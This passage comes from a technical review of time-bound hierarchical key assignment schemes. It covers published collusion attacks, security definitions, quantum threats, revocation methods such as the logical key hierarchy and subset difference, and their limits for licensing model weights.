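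In Crampton's example, one of the single-key schemes of Atallah and colleagues needs a number of steps proportional to log* m, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of m before the result is 1 or less. This function equals 4 for every m from 17 to 65,536, and grows much more slowly than log₂ m, the number of steps in binary decomposition. But Crampton gives the exact number for the log* scheme as 2 log* m + 4, or 12 steps for a year of daily keys, compared with nine for binary decomposition. The log* scheme needs fewer steps only above 4,096 periods, which is more than 11 years of daily keys. Atallah and colleagues also have a single-key version with at most four steps, but its table grows faster.

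Crampton's own bounds show the same effect for table size. His versions with three and four secrets per holder have tables that grow more slowly than the two-secret version's. But for 365 days, his upper bounds are 6,570 entries with two secrets, 7,300 with three and 8,760 with four. Judging by these bounds alone, the additional secrets would shrink the table only in larger systems.

For a developer who licenses model weights, most of these differences are probably unimportant. This is an inference from the sizes involved, since the papers address subscription services and stored documents. Even the 1.6-gigabyte table for three tiers and 365 days is less than 3 percent of the size of a 60-gigabyte model, and an offline customer would need only a few kilobytes of it. Derivation time is as unimportant here as it is with the binary tree, which may well be the best choice for a single class and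 a few hundred periods.

### One key for everything in a period

All of these schemes have a limitation that a better graph can't remove. *Provisioning Time-Based Subscription in NDN* (Sultan, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examines them for use in named data networking, a proposed internet architecture in which users request content by name and routers keep copies to serve to others. Anyone might get a copy from a router, so a video service on such a network has to encrypt its films and ensure that only current subscribers can decrypt them.

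Sultan and colleagues discuss several key assignment schemes, including those of Atallah and Crampton and a later one by Ferrara and colleagues that lets holders verify the public information before deriving a key. They object that these schemes use the same key for all content in a period. If the period is a day, one key opens everything the service encrypts that day. The service could use a separate key for each film, but they expect this to make key management much more complex.

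Their alternative puts the subscription rules into each encrypted item. The service chooses a polynomial that gives the item's key when a user enters any of several valid secrets, and publishes its coefficients with the item. The same encrypted film can serve customers with daily, monthly and yearly subscriptions. The scheme uses pairings and adds some data to every item instead of keeping one table for the whole service.

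Each class has its own period keys, so a provider can separate two items by putting them in different classes. A developer with three separately licensed models could do this easily, but a video service would need thousands of classes to separate thousands of films. If the developer put all three models in one class, a customer licensed for that class could decrypt all of them, and one leaked day key would open every file encrypted under it.

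## What the security proofs cover, and the schemes that were broken

A time-bound scheme has to stay secure when customers pool their secrets, and the early schemes did not. In 2007, Atallah and colleagues listed four that had been broken: Tzeng's original scheme (2002), Chien's (2004), Huang and Chang's (2004), and Yeh's (2005). Other researchers published an attack on each one within about a year.

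### Collusion in the early schemes

Tzeng's scheme was appealing partly because the number of secret values a user holds doesn't depend on the number of classes or periods. *Security of Tzeng's time-bound key assignment scheme for access control* (Yi and Ye, 2003) showed that three users could conspire to obtain keys they should not have. Yi later found a three-user attack on Chien's scheme too. Ateniese and colleagues broke Yeh's scheme in the 2006 conference version of their paper.

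The attack on Huang and Chang's scheme is the easiest to follow. Like Akl and Taylor's method, the scheme uses powers of a secret number, modulo the product of two secret primes. Every class and every period has a public exponent. Raising a class's key to the previous period's exponent gives the class's key for that period, so earlier keys are easy to compute, but computing later ones requires extracting a root. Raising a class's key to the class's own exponent gives a value that is the same for all classes in that period, so anyone with a current subscription can compute it.

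Tang and Mitchell (2004), in *Comments on a cryptographic key assignment scheme*, found that the common value also lets an expired customer move forward. Suppose a newspaper uses the first numbers in Huang and Chang's own example, 5 for the sport package and 17 for January, and let X be the sport key for February. A reader whose sport subscription ended in January has X¹⁷. A reader with a news subscription for February can compute the common value, which is X⁵. Together they can calculate

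(X⁵)⁷ / (X¹⁷)² = X³⁵ / X³⁴ = X

and read the February sport pages, which neither of them has paid for. The method works whenever the two exponents have no common factor. If the news subscription is still running in March, they can do the same again.

Huang and Chang required that an expired secret not lead to any later key, but they stated this only for a single holder. Their example also contains mistakes that one customer could exploit alone. Two of its classes have the exponents 5 and 25, so members of the class with exponent 25 can compute the other class's key by raising their own to the fifth power, even if they have no right to it.

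Bertino, Shang and Wagstaff knew about the attacks on Tzeng's and Chien's schemes when they wrote *An Efficient Time-Bound Hierarchical Key Management Scheme for Secure Broadcasting* (2008). They tried to prevent collusion by combining elliptic curves with hardware. Each customer gets a tamper-resistant device with a built-in clock. The period keys depend on two hash chains, sequences in which each value is the hash of the one before. One chain runs forwards through the periods and the other backwards. A device for days 8 to 14 stores the first chain's value for day 8 and the second chain's value for day 14. It can compute the first chain from day 8 onwards and the second from day 14 backwards, so it has both values only for those days.

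The devices have to hide these values from customers, because a January subscriber and a March subscriber could otherwise combine the start of the first interval with the end of the second and cover February as well. Every device also contains the same master key, which is used to compute every period key. Bertino and colleagues accept that someone who extracted everything from several devices could compute extra keys, but argue that the equipment would cost more than a subscription.

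Bertino, Shang and Wagstaff believed that customers who left their devices intact could not collude successfully. They considered several possible attacks and wrote that they "do not see any way" to carry out the necessary computation without solving a hard problem on elliptic curves. A year later, Sun, Wang and Chen (2009) demonstrated a collusion attack in *On the security of an efficient time-bound hierarchical key management scheme*. Yi (2012) presented two in *Security of Bertino-Shang-Wagstaff Time-Bound Hierarchical Key Management Scheme for Secure Broadcasting*, one that works without breaking into any device and another that requires breaking into only one.

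### Security as an experiment

Checking a scheme against known attacks can't rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. Ateniese and colleagues instead define security through an experiment that covers every possible coalition at once. An adversary, which can be any efficient algorithm, tries to learn something about one period key. For the newspaper's April sport key, the experiment goes like this:

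1. The issuer runs Gen, which produces all the secrets, all the period keys and the public table.
2. The adversary receives the table and the secret for every class and interval that doesn't give access to the April sport key.
3. The adversary also receives a string. In one version of the experiment, this is the real April sport key. In the other, it is a random string of the same length.
4. The adversary outputs 1 or 0, depending on whether it takes the string for the real key.

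With three packages and 12 months, there are 234 secrets. April falls within 36 intervals, and both the full package and the sport package include sport, so 72 of the secrets give access to the sport key for April. The adversary gets the other 162. This is the largest possible coalition, and a scheme that withstands it also withstands every smaller one.

The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 in the two versions:

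advantage = | Pr[output 1, given the real key] − Pr[output 1, given a random string] |

An adversary that ignores the string and guesses has an advantage of zero. A scheme has key indistinguishability if, for every class and period, the advantage of every efficient adversary is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/τ as the security parameter τ grows. Huang and Chang's scheme fails this test because the adversary has both secrets needed to calculate X and only has to compare the result with the string.

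A weaker definition, security against key recovery, requires only that the adversary can't compute the whole key. Akl and Taylor's method illustrates the difference. If the full package has exponent 1 and the sport package has exponent 6, a sport subscriber holds K₀⁶ and can't work out K₀, the key to the full package. But they can test a candidate for K₀ by raising it to the sixth power and comparing the result with their own key.

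Ateniese and colleagues prove that key indistinguishability implies security against key recovery, but not the other way round. Key indistinguishability is more useful in practice, because a cipher's security proof normally assumes a random key. Atallah and colleagues say their basic method of deriving keys along edges is sufficient against key recovery. But someone with a child node's key can use the table entry to test a guess at the parent's key, much as the sport subscriber can.

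Freire, Paterson and Poettering (2012), in *Simple, Efficient and Strongly KI-Secure Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes*, proposed an even stricter model for schemes without time periods. Their adversary also gets the encryption keys of the classes above its target, since those keys might leak in use. They argued that this model is strictly stronger than ordinary indistinguishability, but Cafaro, Civino and Masucci (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Two Security Notions for Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes*, proved the two equivalent for schemes that are secure against unlimited computing power. Under the ordinary definition, a sport subscriber, who knows the sport key, must learn nothing about the full package's key. The two keys must therefore be independent, so a leaked full-package key can't help anyone find the sport key.

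Key indistinguishability protects the keys but doesn't necessarily hide which tiers exist and how they relate. De Santis and colleagues show this in *Anonymous Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes* with a counterexample based on Akl and Taylor's scheme, and they give a transformation that hides the hierarchy in some other schemes. A developer who didn't want customers to know about a restricted tier would need a scheme that also hides the hierarchy.

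### Choosing a target in advance

The adversary in the experiment is static, meaning its target is fixed from the start. A real attacker might study the table and buy a few subscriptions before deciding which key to attack. Ateniese and colleagues model this with an adaptive adversary, which requests secrets one at a time and can choose its target at any point. After receiving the string, it can request more secrets, as long as none of them gives access to the target.

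They prove that a scheme is secure against adaptive adversaries exactly when it is secure against static ones. Adaptive security implies static security because an adaptive adversary can always behave like a static one. For the other direction, suppose some adaptive adversary breaks the scheme. A static adversary targeting the April sport key can run the adaptive one as a subroutine and answer its requests using the 162 secrets the static adversary already has. If the adaptive adversary chooses the same target, the static one passes on the string and copies the answer. If it chooses a different target, or requests one of the 72 missing secrets, the static adversary stops and outputs 0.

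The newspaper has only 36 period keys, so for at least one of them the static adversary keeps at least 1/36 of the adaptive adversary's advantage. In general, the advantage shrinks by at most a factor of the number of classes times the number of periods. For three classes and 365 days, this factor is 1,095, a loss of about ten bits of security, which is small for a scheme with 256-bit keys. Guessing the target works less well for general pseudorandom functions because they can have 2¹²⁸ or more inputs. This is one reason adaptive security for the tree-based functions took separate work.

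The equivalence shortens proofs because a researcher can fix the target at the start and doesn't have to handle requests in an unpredictable order. Atallah and colleagues use it this way, proving only static security for their own schemes.

In the two-level encryption scheme, for example, the table contains the April sport key encrypted once under each of the 72 secrets that give access to it. The proof replaces these entries one by one with encryptions of an unrelated random string. After the last replacement, nothing in the table depends on the real key, so the adversary can't tell it from a random string. If the adversary behaved differently after any one replacement, it would have distinguished two encrypted messages without the secret used to encrypt them, which would break the encryption scheme. Its total advantage is therefore at most about 72 times what an attacker could achieve against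 the encryption itself.

### What the issuer and the holders must do

The proofs assume an honest issuer that runs Gen correctly and keeps the results secret. The issuer knows every period key and can produce any holder's secret, so an employee with access to its records could decrypt the content of every class and period, unless several parties share the issuer's role. If a customer's secret turns up online, the secret alone doesn't prove that the customer leaked it, because the issuer had it too. A dishonest issuer would be a greater danger for a service that stores other people's data than for a developer that licenses its own weights, because the developer already has the weights in plaintext.

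Ateniese and colleagues also assume a secure channel from the issuer to each holder. Anyone who intercepts a secret can compute everything its holder can. The channel is needed only once per subscription, so a company could deliver the secret on a smart card or a USB stick.

The adversary in the experiment can read the public table but can't change it. In practice, somebody might tamper with a copy on a download server and cause honest customers to compute wrong keys. Bertino and colleagues suggest digitally signing the public values so that customers can check them. *Verifiable Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes* (Ferrara, Paci and Ricciardi, 2021) adds a verification procedure to the key assignment scheme itself. For a customer who only decrypts model files, a wrong key would probably be more of a nuisance than a leak, because the file wouldn't open.

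The security definitions do not cover holders who are entitled to a key and give it away. An adversary with any one of the 72 missing secrets could compute the April sport key, and no scheme of this kind could prevent it. Like the nodes of Briscoe's tree, a secret or a period key works for anyone who has it. Customers can also pass on the decrypted content, which for a model is the weights, and these can then be used without any key.

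*Hierarchical Key Assignment Schemes with Key Rotation* (De Santis and Masucci, 2024) describes schemes that reduce the damage from leaked keys and secrets by replacing them regularly, without setting up the whole system again. A customer can still pass on the new ones.

### Hardness assumptions and quantum computers

All the schemes with short secrets rely on some problem being hard to solve, and nobody has proved that these problems are hard. A scheme that withstood unlimited computing power would need much longer secrets. Its period keys would have to be independent of each other, as in the proof by Cafaro and colleagues, so a holder's secret would have to contain at least as much information as all the keys it can be used to derive, and would be at least as long as a list of them.

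The table lists the assumption behind each group of schemes and the strongest guarantee in the comparison by Ateniese and colleagues. The last column is an inference from Shor's and Grover's quantum algorithms.

| Scheme | Assumption | Proven guarantee | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level encryption | The symmetric encryption is secure | Key indistinguishability | Faster key search, still infeasible for 256-bit keys |
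| Atallah and colleagues' schemes | The symmetric encryption and the pseudorandom function are secure | Key indistinguishability | Same as above |
| Akl–Taylor exponents | RSA is hard to break | Key recovery only | Broken |
| Pairing-based | A variant of the Diffie–Hellman problem for pairings is hard | Key indistinguishability | Broken if holders collude |

In 2006, Wang and Laih added time periods to Akl and Taylor's method, as did Tzeng in a second attempt, but without a formal definition of security. D'Arco and colleagues later proved these schemes secure, provided that the issuer chooses the exponents properly. However, a large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could factor the public number M. A single customer could then extract roots to work up to K₀, from which every other key can be derived.

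Shor's algorithm can also find the exponents hidden in the pairing-based scheme's secrets. The public table alone would not be enough to compute a period key, because none of its values depend on the period. But suppose one reader has a news subscription for March and April, and another had a sport subscription for March only. Their secrets would reveal three products:

- π(news) · δ(March)
- π(news) · δ(April)
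- π(sport) · δ(March)

Multiplying the last two and dividing by the first gives π(sport) · δ(April), the exponent in the secret for sport in April. The two readers' collusion would have succeeded, like that of the customers in Huang and Chang's scheme.

Symmetric methods are much more resistant to quantum attack. Grover's algorithm would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. The binary tree is also resistant if the issuer uses a suitable hash function. But if the issuer sends the secrets over an ordinary internet connection protected by RSA or elliptic curves, an eavesdropper could record the transfer and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists.

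Attacks on symmetric ciphers can also improve. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers working with an AI model found a new attack on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attack works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires, and affects no systems in use. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms, so their joint statement doesn't show whether any of the schemes discussed here are affected.

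Anyone can keep a copy of an encrypted model from a public website and wait for a better attack. The assumptions behind its encryption therefore have to hold for as long as the weights are worth protecting, even if every licence expires within 90 days.

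## Revoking access before the interval ends

A time-bound scheme ends access automatically on the last day of an interval, but ending it sooner takes more work from the issuer. Suppose a customer with a licence for days 91 to 180 stops paying on day 120. They can still use their secret to derive the keys for all the remaining days. If they have saved their part of the public table, they can do this at once, without contacting the issuer again.

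The issuer can't take the secret back or change which keys its holder can derive from it. The issuer can only stop using those keys and give everyone else new ones.

### Replacing the period keys

Ateniese and colleagues describe how to revoke access early when the hierarchy changes. The issuer can delete an edge, which ends one class's access to another, or delete a whole class. Suppose the newspaper removes sport from its full package from July onwards. In the two-level encryption scheme, the issuer chooses a new sport key for each month from July to December. It encrypts each new key under the secret of every interval in the sport class that contains that month, and publishes the results in the public table. It publishes no such entries for the full package. Full subscribers can still compute the old sport keys, but the newspaper no longer uses them.

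July falls within 42 intervals, August within 40, and so on down to 12 for December, so the change takes 182 new entries. The paper's formula gives only 56 because it leaves out intervals that began before the change. This looks like a mistake, because without the missing entries a reader with a sport subscription from May to September would lose access in July along with the full subscribers.

To delete a class, the issuer deletes all of its edges in this way and then removes the class from the hierarchy. Adding an edge is simpler because the issuer keeps the existing keys and publishes extra entries for the class that gains access.

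The pairing-based scheme needs far fewer changes. The issuer picks one new secret number for the sport keys and recomputes one public value for each class that still has access, however many periods are left. In the newspaper's case, that is one value instead of 182.

Neither scheme requires the issuer to reissue any secrets, which Ateniese and colleagues consider an important advantage. A sport subscriber who received their secret on a smart card can keep using the card, but they need the new table entries. If they work offline from a saved copy of the old table, they will compute the old July key, which won't open the July sport pages. When one group of customers is removed, the others therefore need an update, although it is public and doesn't need a secure channel.

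Changing the keys also does not protect content that the issuer has already encrypted under the old ones. This matters little for a daily newspaper, which encrypts each new edition under a new key anyway, but more for a large file that stays online for months. The issuer has to encrypt the file again, and even then, anyone who saved the old version and can compute the old key can still open it. For a wrapped model, the developer would have to choose a new data key and encrypt all 60 gigabytes again. Wrapping the same data key under a new period key would not be enough, because the revoked customer may have kept the data key.

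The number of table entries grows quickly when the periods are days. In a 365-day system, an interval that contains day 183 can start on any of 183 days and end on any of 183 days, so there are 33,489 such intervals, each with its own public value for that day's key. Replacing that key for one class takes about 1.1 megabytes of new entries. Replacing every key from day 183 to the end of the year takes 4,102,372 entries, or 131 megabytes. Most of these intervals will probably have no customers, and their entries could be omitted without locking anyone out, but the published procedure doesn't include this shortcut.

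Schemes with smaller tables are harder to update. In Crampton's binary decomposition, a customer with access from March to November derives the secret for July to November on the way to the September key. Any customers who bought exactly that interval hold the same secret. If the issuer revokes the first customer's access and uses that secret to distribute a new September key, the revoked customer can compute the new key too. To prevent this, the issuer would have to send the July-to-November customers a new secret. The two-level scheme avoids this problem because its customers never learn the secret of another interval. A binary tree has no table to change, so the issuer would have to send new nodes to everyone whose interval includes the affected days.

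### Customers who share a secret

By definition, a time-bound scheme has one secret for each class and interval, so forty customers who buy the same tier for the same dates all receive the same 32 bytes. The issuer can leave that interval out when it publishes new keys, but this cuts off all forty. To remove just one, it would have to send the other 39 a new secret over a secure channel. Ateniese and colleagues give procedures for removing classes and edges, but not for removing a single customer.

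Shared secrets also make leaks harder to investigate, because any of the forty customers could be the source.

How often this causes trouble depends on how the developer sells access. If periods are daily and fifty customers all start on different days, the developer may never give two of them the same secret. If it sells annual licences that start on January 1, every customer in a tier will have the same secret. The developer could put each customer in a separate class, but it would then have to encrypt every period key separately for each customer, which is ordinary key wrapping and loses most of the benefit of a time-bound scheme.

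### Adding periods after the last one

An issuer may also want to keep a system running longer than planned. *A time-bound hierarchical key assignment cryptosystem with no lifetime limit* (2007) describes most schemes published by then as extremely difficult to extend. An extension might change existing keys, which would require the issuer to re-encrypt its data. The paper proposes a scheme that can be extended without changing any existing key.

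The problem can arise with the hash chains of Bertino, Shang and Wagstaff. In the backward chain, each day's value is the hash of the next day's. To add a day at the end, the issuer would have to reverse the hash function or start a new chain.

Other schemes are easier to extend. The pairing-based scheme has no fixed last period, so the issuer only has to pick a random number for each new period. In the two-level scheme, no existing interval contains the added period, so all the old secrets and entries can stay unchanged. Adding day 366 to a 365-day system creates 366 new intervals and 67,161 new entries per class. An issuer that uses a binary tree can start a second tree when the first runs out, and give nodes from both trees to customers whose licences cross the boundary. Atallah and colleagues also extend the lifetime of their three-key scheme in the full version of their paper.

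### A key hierarchy for groups that change all the time

Researchers in secure group communication wanted instead to be able to remove any member at any moment, and they were willing to send messages to all the others to do it. Wallner, Harder and Agee (1999) wrote *Key Management for Multicast* for the US National Security Agency with military simulations in mind. Such a simulation might have a thousand or more participants, a tenth of whom could change within a minute, and the system might have to remove someone within a second.

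The members of such a group all share one key. When someone leaves, the server must replace that key, and it can't send the new key encrypted under the old one. The straightforward method is to encrypt the new key separately for each remaining member, which takes 1,023 encryptions in a group of 1,024.

Wallner and colleagues considered a method that needs only one short message to remove a member. Each member has a number and a matching secret value, which every other member holds. To remove member 20, the server announces the number 20 in plain text, and the others compute a new group key from the old one and value 20, which member 20 lacks. But every member has to store 1,023 values, and removed members can collude. If members 20 and 21 have both been removed, each has the value the other lacks, so together they can compute the new key.

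The method they recommend is now usually called the logical key hierarchy. Wong, Gouda and Lam proposed it independently in *Secure Group Communications Using Key Graphs* (1998). The server arranges the members as the leaves of a tree and gives every node above them a random key. Each member holds their own key and all the keys on the path up to the root, whose key is the group key.

In Wallner and colleagues' example there are 16 users, and user 11 holds their own key and the keys F, K, N and O, where O is the group key. To remove user 11, the server replaces all four, starting at the bottom:

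- It encrypts the new F under user 12's own key.
- It encrypts the new K under the new F, and also under E, which users 9 and 10 share.
- It encrypts the new N under the new K, and also under L, which users 13 to 16 share.
- It encrypts the new O under the new N, and also under M, which users 1 to 8 share.

This takes seven encrypted keys. User 11 has none of the keys the server used to encrypt them, and teaming up with other removed users doesn't help.

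Removing one member from a tree of depth d in which every node has k children takes at most kd − 1 encrypted keys. A binary tree for 1,024 members has a depth of ten, so a removal takes 19 encrypted keys (20 by Wong and colleagues' approximate formula). With four children per node, the depth falls to five. The server still sends 19 keys, but each member stores six instead of eleven. Wong and colleagues built a prototype server and tested it with up to 8,192 clients. It worked best with about four children per node, and its processing time grew with the logarithm of the group's size.

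Most of the burden of revoking a member falls on the members who stay. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, point out that they all have to be connected during an update and replace their keys. A member who misses an update can't read later messages, and may not be able to decrypt later updates, until the server helps them catch up. A member's keys are therefore state that has to be kept current, unlike the fixed secret in a time-bound scheme.

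In a key hierarchy, the server also has to act when a subscription expires, because it must remove that member in the same way as one who has leaked a key. If 1,024 customers had 90-day licences with evenly spread end dates and none of them renewed, the server would have to make about 11 removals a day. This would be easy for a pay-television company whose receivers are always on, but it would work very badly for a customer who runs a model on an isolated network.

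### Receivers that never change their keys

Naor and colleagues wanted to revoke devices that can't receive updates. Their main example is a DVD player, which gets its keys in the factory and may never be online. After that it receives only discs, so each new disc has to carry the current state of the system.

The publisher encrypts the content under a fresh session key. It then divides the players it hasn't revoked into a few groups, encrypts the session key once for each group, and puts the results in a header at the start of the disc. A player finds its group, computes that group's key and uses it to decrypt the session key. A revoked player belongs to none of the groups, so it can't decrypt the session key.

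The quality of the method depends on how few groups can cover everyone else. In the subset-difference method, the players are again the leaves of a binary tree, and each group consists of everyone under one node except those under a second node further down. In a system with 16 players, the publisher can revoke player 11 with a single group, "everyone except 11". If it revokes players 9 and 13, it needs three:

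- players 1 to 8
- players 9 to 12, except 9
- players 13 to 16, except 13

Naor and colleagues prove that r revocations never require more than 2r − 1 groups. For ten revocations, the header contains at most 19 encrypted copies of the session key, however many players there are. Simulations in the same paper suggest about 1.25 groups per revocation when the revoked players are spread at random, which means 12 to 13 copies for ten revocations.

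A player must be able to compute the key of every group it might belong to. In a system with 1,024 players, each belongs to about 4,000 possible groups, so storing each key separately would be wasteful. Naor and colleagues instead derive the keys using the tree of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which also yields period keys from a single root. For each node of the players' tree, the publisher chooses a random label and derives from it labels for all the nodes below. The key for "everyone under node i except those under node j" comes from the label that node j gets when the derivation starts at node i.

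A player must not be able to compute this key if it is itself under node j. The publisher therefore gives it the labels of the nodes that branch off the path between node i and the player, but none on the path itself. From these it can derive the label of every node below i except its own ancestors. With N players, each one stores

½(log₂ N)² + ½ log₂ N + 1

labels. For 1,024 players that is 50 + 5 + 1, or 56 labels, which take up 1,792 bytes at 32 bytes each. To read a disc, the player needs at most ten derivation steps and one decryption.

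Naor and colleagues also describe the simpler complete subtree method, which uses only whole branches of the tree as groups. It requires less storage but longer headers. The table compares both methods with the logical key hierarchy for 1,024 members in a binary tree.

| | Logical key hierarchy | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by each member | 11 keys | 11 keys | 56 labels |
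| Encrypted keys to remove one member | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| Encrypted keys to remove ten members | up to 190, one removal at a time | up to 66 | up to 19 |
| When the sender transmits them | Once per removal | With all later content | With all later content |
| Members' keys change | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows show the main difference. In a key hierarchy, the server deals with each departure once. In the other two methods, the header has to exclude every player revoked so far, so it keeps growing. With 100 revoked players, the subset-difference header can contain 199 encrypted keys, or about 6 kilobytes, which would be negligible next to a file of model weights.

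Unlike a time-bound scheme, the subset-difference method can revoke one customer's access without affecting anyone else's, because no two receivers have the same set of labels. Naor and colleagues also show how to trace leaked keys by feeding test messages to a pirate decoder and observing which ones it decrypts. This lets the publisher disable the decoder, though it may not reveal every receiver whose keys went into it.

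Revocation applies only to later discs, so a player that the publisher revokes in July can still play everything released in June. A revoked customer could also record encrypted broadcasts, register again under a new name and use the new keys to open the recordings. Naor and colleagues prevent this by treating all unassigned identities as revoked from the beginning. If the publisher assigns identities in order, the unassigned ones are next to each other in the tree, and excluding them counts as at most log₂ N extra revocations for N players, or ten for 1,024.

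The subset-difference method sends the header with the content, so it avoids the regular key updates that Atallah and colleagues disliked in broadcast encryption. Their other objection still applies, because the method controls access to a single resource instead of a hierarchy. It also has no built-in expiry, so the issuer has to add customers to the revoked set when their subscriptions end. The header could then grow with every lapsed subscription, even if no customer misbehaved. Revoking everyone under one node of the tree counts as a single revocation, which can limit this growth somewhat. Naor and colleagues suggest revoking all the players from one manufacturer this way.

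### How long a period should be

An issuer that doesn't want to replace keys or keep a list of revoked customers can sell short intervals and renew them. If a customer must collect a new secret every week, the issuer can cut them off by withholding the next one. *Revoke and Let Live* (2012), which presents a key management interface for embedded devices, calls this passive revocation, as opposed to active revocation, in which the issuer sends messages to the devices. The paper proves that with passive revocation, the system becomes secure again once enough time has passed since a key leaked, even if the attacker tries to use that key to obtain others. The keys in its design carry expiry dates, which are only useful on a device that knows the time, whereas in a time-bound scheme the customer never receives what they would need to compute later keys.

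No interval can be shorter than one period, so the length of a period limits how finely the issuer can control access. With monthly periods, a customer who leaks their secret on the second day of the month keeps access for about four more weeks, even if they have to renew every month. With daily periods and weekly renewals, they keep it for at most a week. Shorter periods also limit the damage from a leaked period key. Atallah and colleagues expect periods to be a day or shorter in most systems, partly so that customers can start a subscription on any day.

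But short periods make the table larger. The figures below are for one class over one year.

| Length of a period | Periods | Two-level encryption, public values | Binary decomposition, public values | Binary tree, most secrets per holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 12 | 364 | 132 | 6 |
| Week | 52 | 24,804 | 2,652 | 10 |
| Day | 365 | 8,171,255 | 132,860 | 16 |
| Hour | 8,760 | about 112 billion | 76,728,840 | 26 |

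Halving the period length makes the two-level table about eight times as large and the binary decomposition table about four times as large. With hourly periods, the two-level table would take up 3.6 terabytes, around 60 times the size of the 60-gigabyte model it might protect. The binary tree scales much better, since no holder needs more than 832 bytes of secrets even with hourly periods.

Replacing keys when members leave involves a similar tradeoff. In *Batch Rekeying for Secure Group Communications*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2001) consider it inefficient to change the keys after every departure, and warn that keys and data can get out of sync. They instead collect requests and process them in batches. A longer wait between batches means fewer key updates, but a member who has left can keep reading until the next batch is processed.

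Frequent renewals also reduce the benefit of deriving keys offline. A customer with a 90-day licence needs one delivery if the interval covers all 90 days, 13 if they renew every week and 90 if they renew every day. With daily renewals, the issuer sends a new secret for each period, so the scheme saves work only for customers who need the keys of several classes.

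## Why a decrypted model does not expire

Revocation and shorter periods limit which keys a customer can use in future, but neither affects anything the customer has already decrypted. This hardly matters for a newspaper, but a model is a single file that can stay useful long after a customer decrypts it.

### A newspaper and a file of weights

Cryptographers designed time-bound schemes for content that keeps arriving. Ateniese and colleagues use the example of a newspaper, Bertino and colleagues write about pay television, and Atallah and colleagues describe a video stream whose key changes at least once a day. When a newspaper subscription ends on March 31, the reader can still open every issue from March. The publisher loses little, because readers mostly pay for the next day's news, and the publisher encrypts issues from April 1 onward with keys that this reader can't compute.

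Suppose a developer wraps a model's data key under the period key for March, and a customer decrypts the model that month. On April 1 the developer switches to the April key. The customer can't compute it, but they don't need it if they still have the plaintext weights. If they have deleted the weights but kept the data key, they can decrypt their copy of the encrypted file again. Even if they have deleted both, they can derive the March key again, because Der's output doesn't depend on the date.

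Gen and Der only produce keys, and the security experiment tests only whether an adversary learns anything about one of them. A scheme can therefore pass this test perfectly while the customer keeps running the decrypted model after access expires. This is an inference from the published definitions, which don't mention models.

Atallah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer buys two weeks of access to data from 1920. Like a model, that data is already complete when access begins. The keys could stop the customer from decrypting anything more after two weeks, but not from rereading what they had saved.

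The CryptoTensors file format has the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues designed it to protect against an attacker who has the whole encrypted file but none of the keys. They assume the key service is trustworthy and leave its protection and the distribution of keys out of scope. Each file can carry two sets of access rules, one for the key service and one for the loading software on the customer's machine.

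After these checks, the software decrypts each matrix of weights when the model first needs it and keeps the plaintext in memory. In one test, reading a matrix of about 300 megabytes took 0.375 seconds the first time and 0.091 seconds the second time, when it was already decrypted. An end date in the rules would therefore not stop a model that is already running. It could stop the customer from reloading the model, if reloading required the key service. But after one authorised load, the plaintext weights are in the memory of a machine the customer controls, and the customer can copy them.

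### What a lapsed customer loses when the model changes

A developer might reply that a model is more a series of frequent releases than a single file. If a better version comes out every month, a model licence starts to resemble a newspaper subscription.

Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a system with regular updates of this kind. They want most AI models to run on customers' own computers instead of in data centres. To save bandwidth, the developer's server compares the new weights with the old ones and sends only those that have changed by more than a small threshold, typically 0.0001, and their positions. They estimate that a minor update changes 2 to 5 percent of the weights and needs 95 to 98 percent less bandwidth than sending the whole model. For the 140-gigabyte model in their example, the update would be 2.8 to 7 gigabytes. The real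 figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the estimate doesn't seem to include the positions.

Their system doesn't use time-bound keys. But if a developer did encrypt each month's update under that month's period key, a customer whose licence ended in March couldn't read the April update. They would still have the March version, and at least 95 percent of its weights would be the same or nearly the same as in the April version. That percentage is a poor measure of quality, because changing a few weights can make a big difference. But the March version was good enough to sell in March and would work just as well in April, so the customer would lose only the improvement.

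How much that is worth depends on the update. Vinjam and Narukulla's examples of minor updates are safety patches and refinements based on human feedback. A business would probably want both, but someone who plans to misuse the model may prefer it without the safety patch. A switch to a different family of models is a bigger loss for a lapsed customer, because it requires a full download. The customer gets no part of the new model and could fall far behind if it is much better.

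Lapsed customers can also try to improve the old version by training it further. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to make this more expensive by replacing parts of the network with deeper ones that perform about as well in use but cost more to train. Customers with harmless plans pay more too, and the method doesn't stop anyone from running the model as it is.

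Updates therefore give customers a reason to renew, which may be all a developer needs commercially. They are much less useful for taking an ability away, because a model that can find software vulnerabilities before the licence expires can still find them afterwards.

Vinjam and Narukulla consider it an advantage that customers can keep running a model without the developer, and one of their slogans is "Infer Locally Forever". They also propose licences that tie the decryption key to one device's security hardware, so a copied file won't open on any other device. Such a licence restricts where the customer can use the weights, but not for how long.

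### Locking the model itself

Other researchers try to change the model so that it gives good results only to someone who has a secret. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, calls this "model locking" and notes that the field is still small compared with watermarking, which can help show who owns a model but doesn't prevent its use.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a lock called AdaLoc, whose key is a subset of the model's weights and their positions in the network. To create the key, the owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of their weights' absolute values and selects the top 5 percent. Locking the model sets the selected weights to zero, and unlocking it restores their original values.

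Removing so few weights can disable a network because the largest weights have the most influence and the damage builds up from layer to layer. A network can't distinguish one input from another if its output hardly varies. Under simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the output can vary and show that the limit's main term shrinks by at least 5 percent per layer, so less than 8 percent of it is left after 50 layers.

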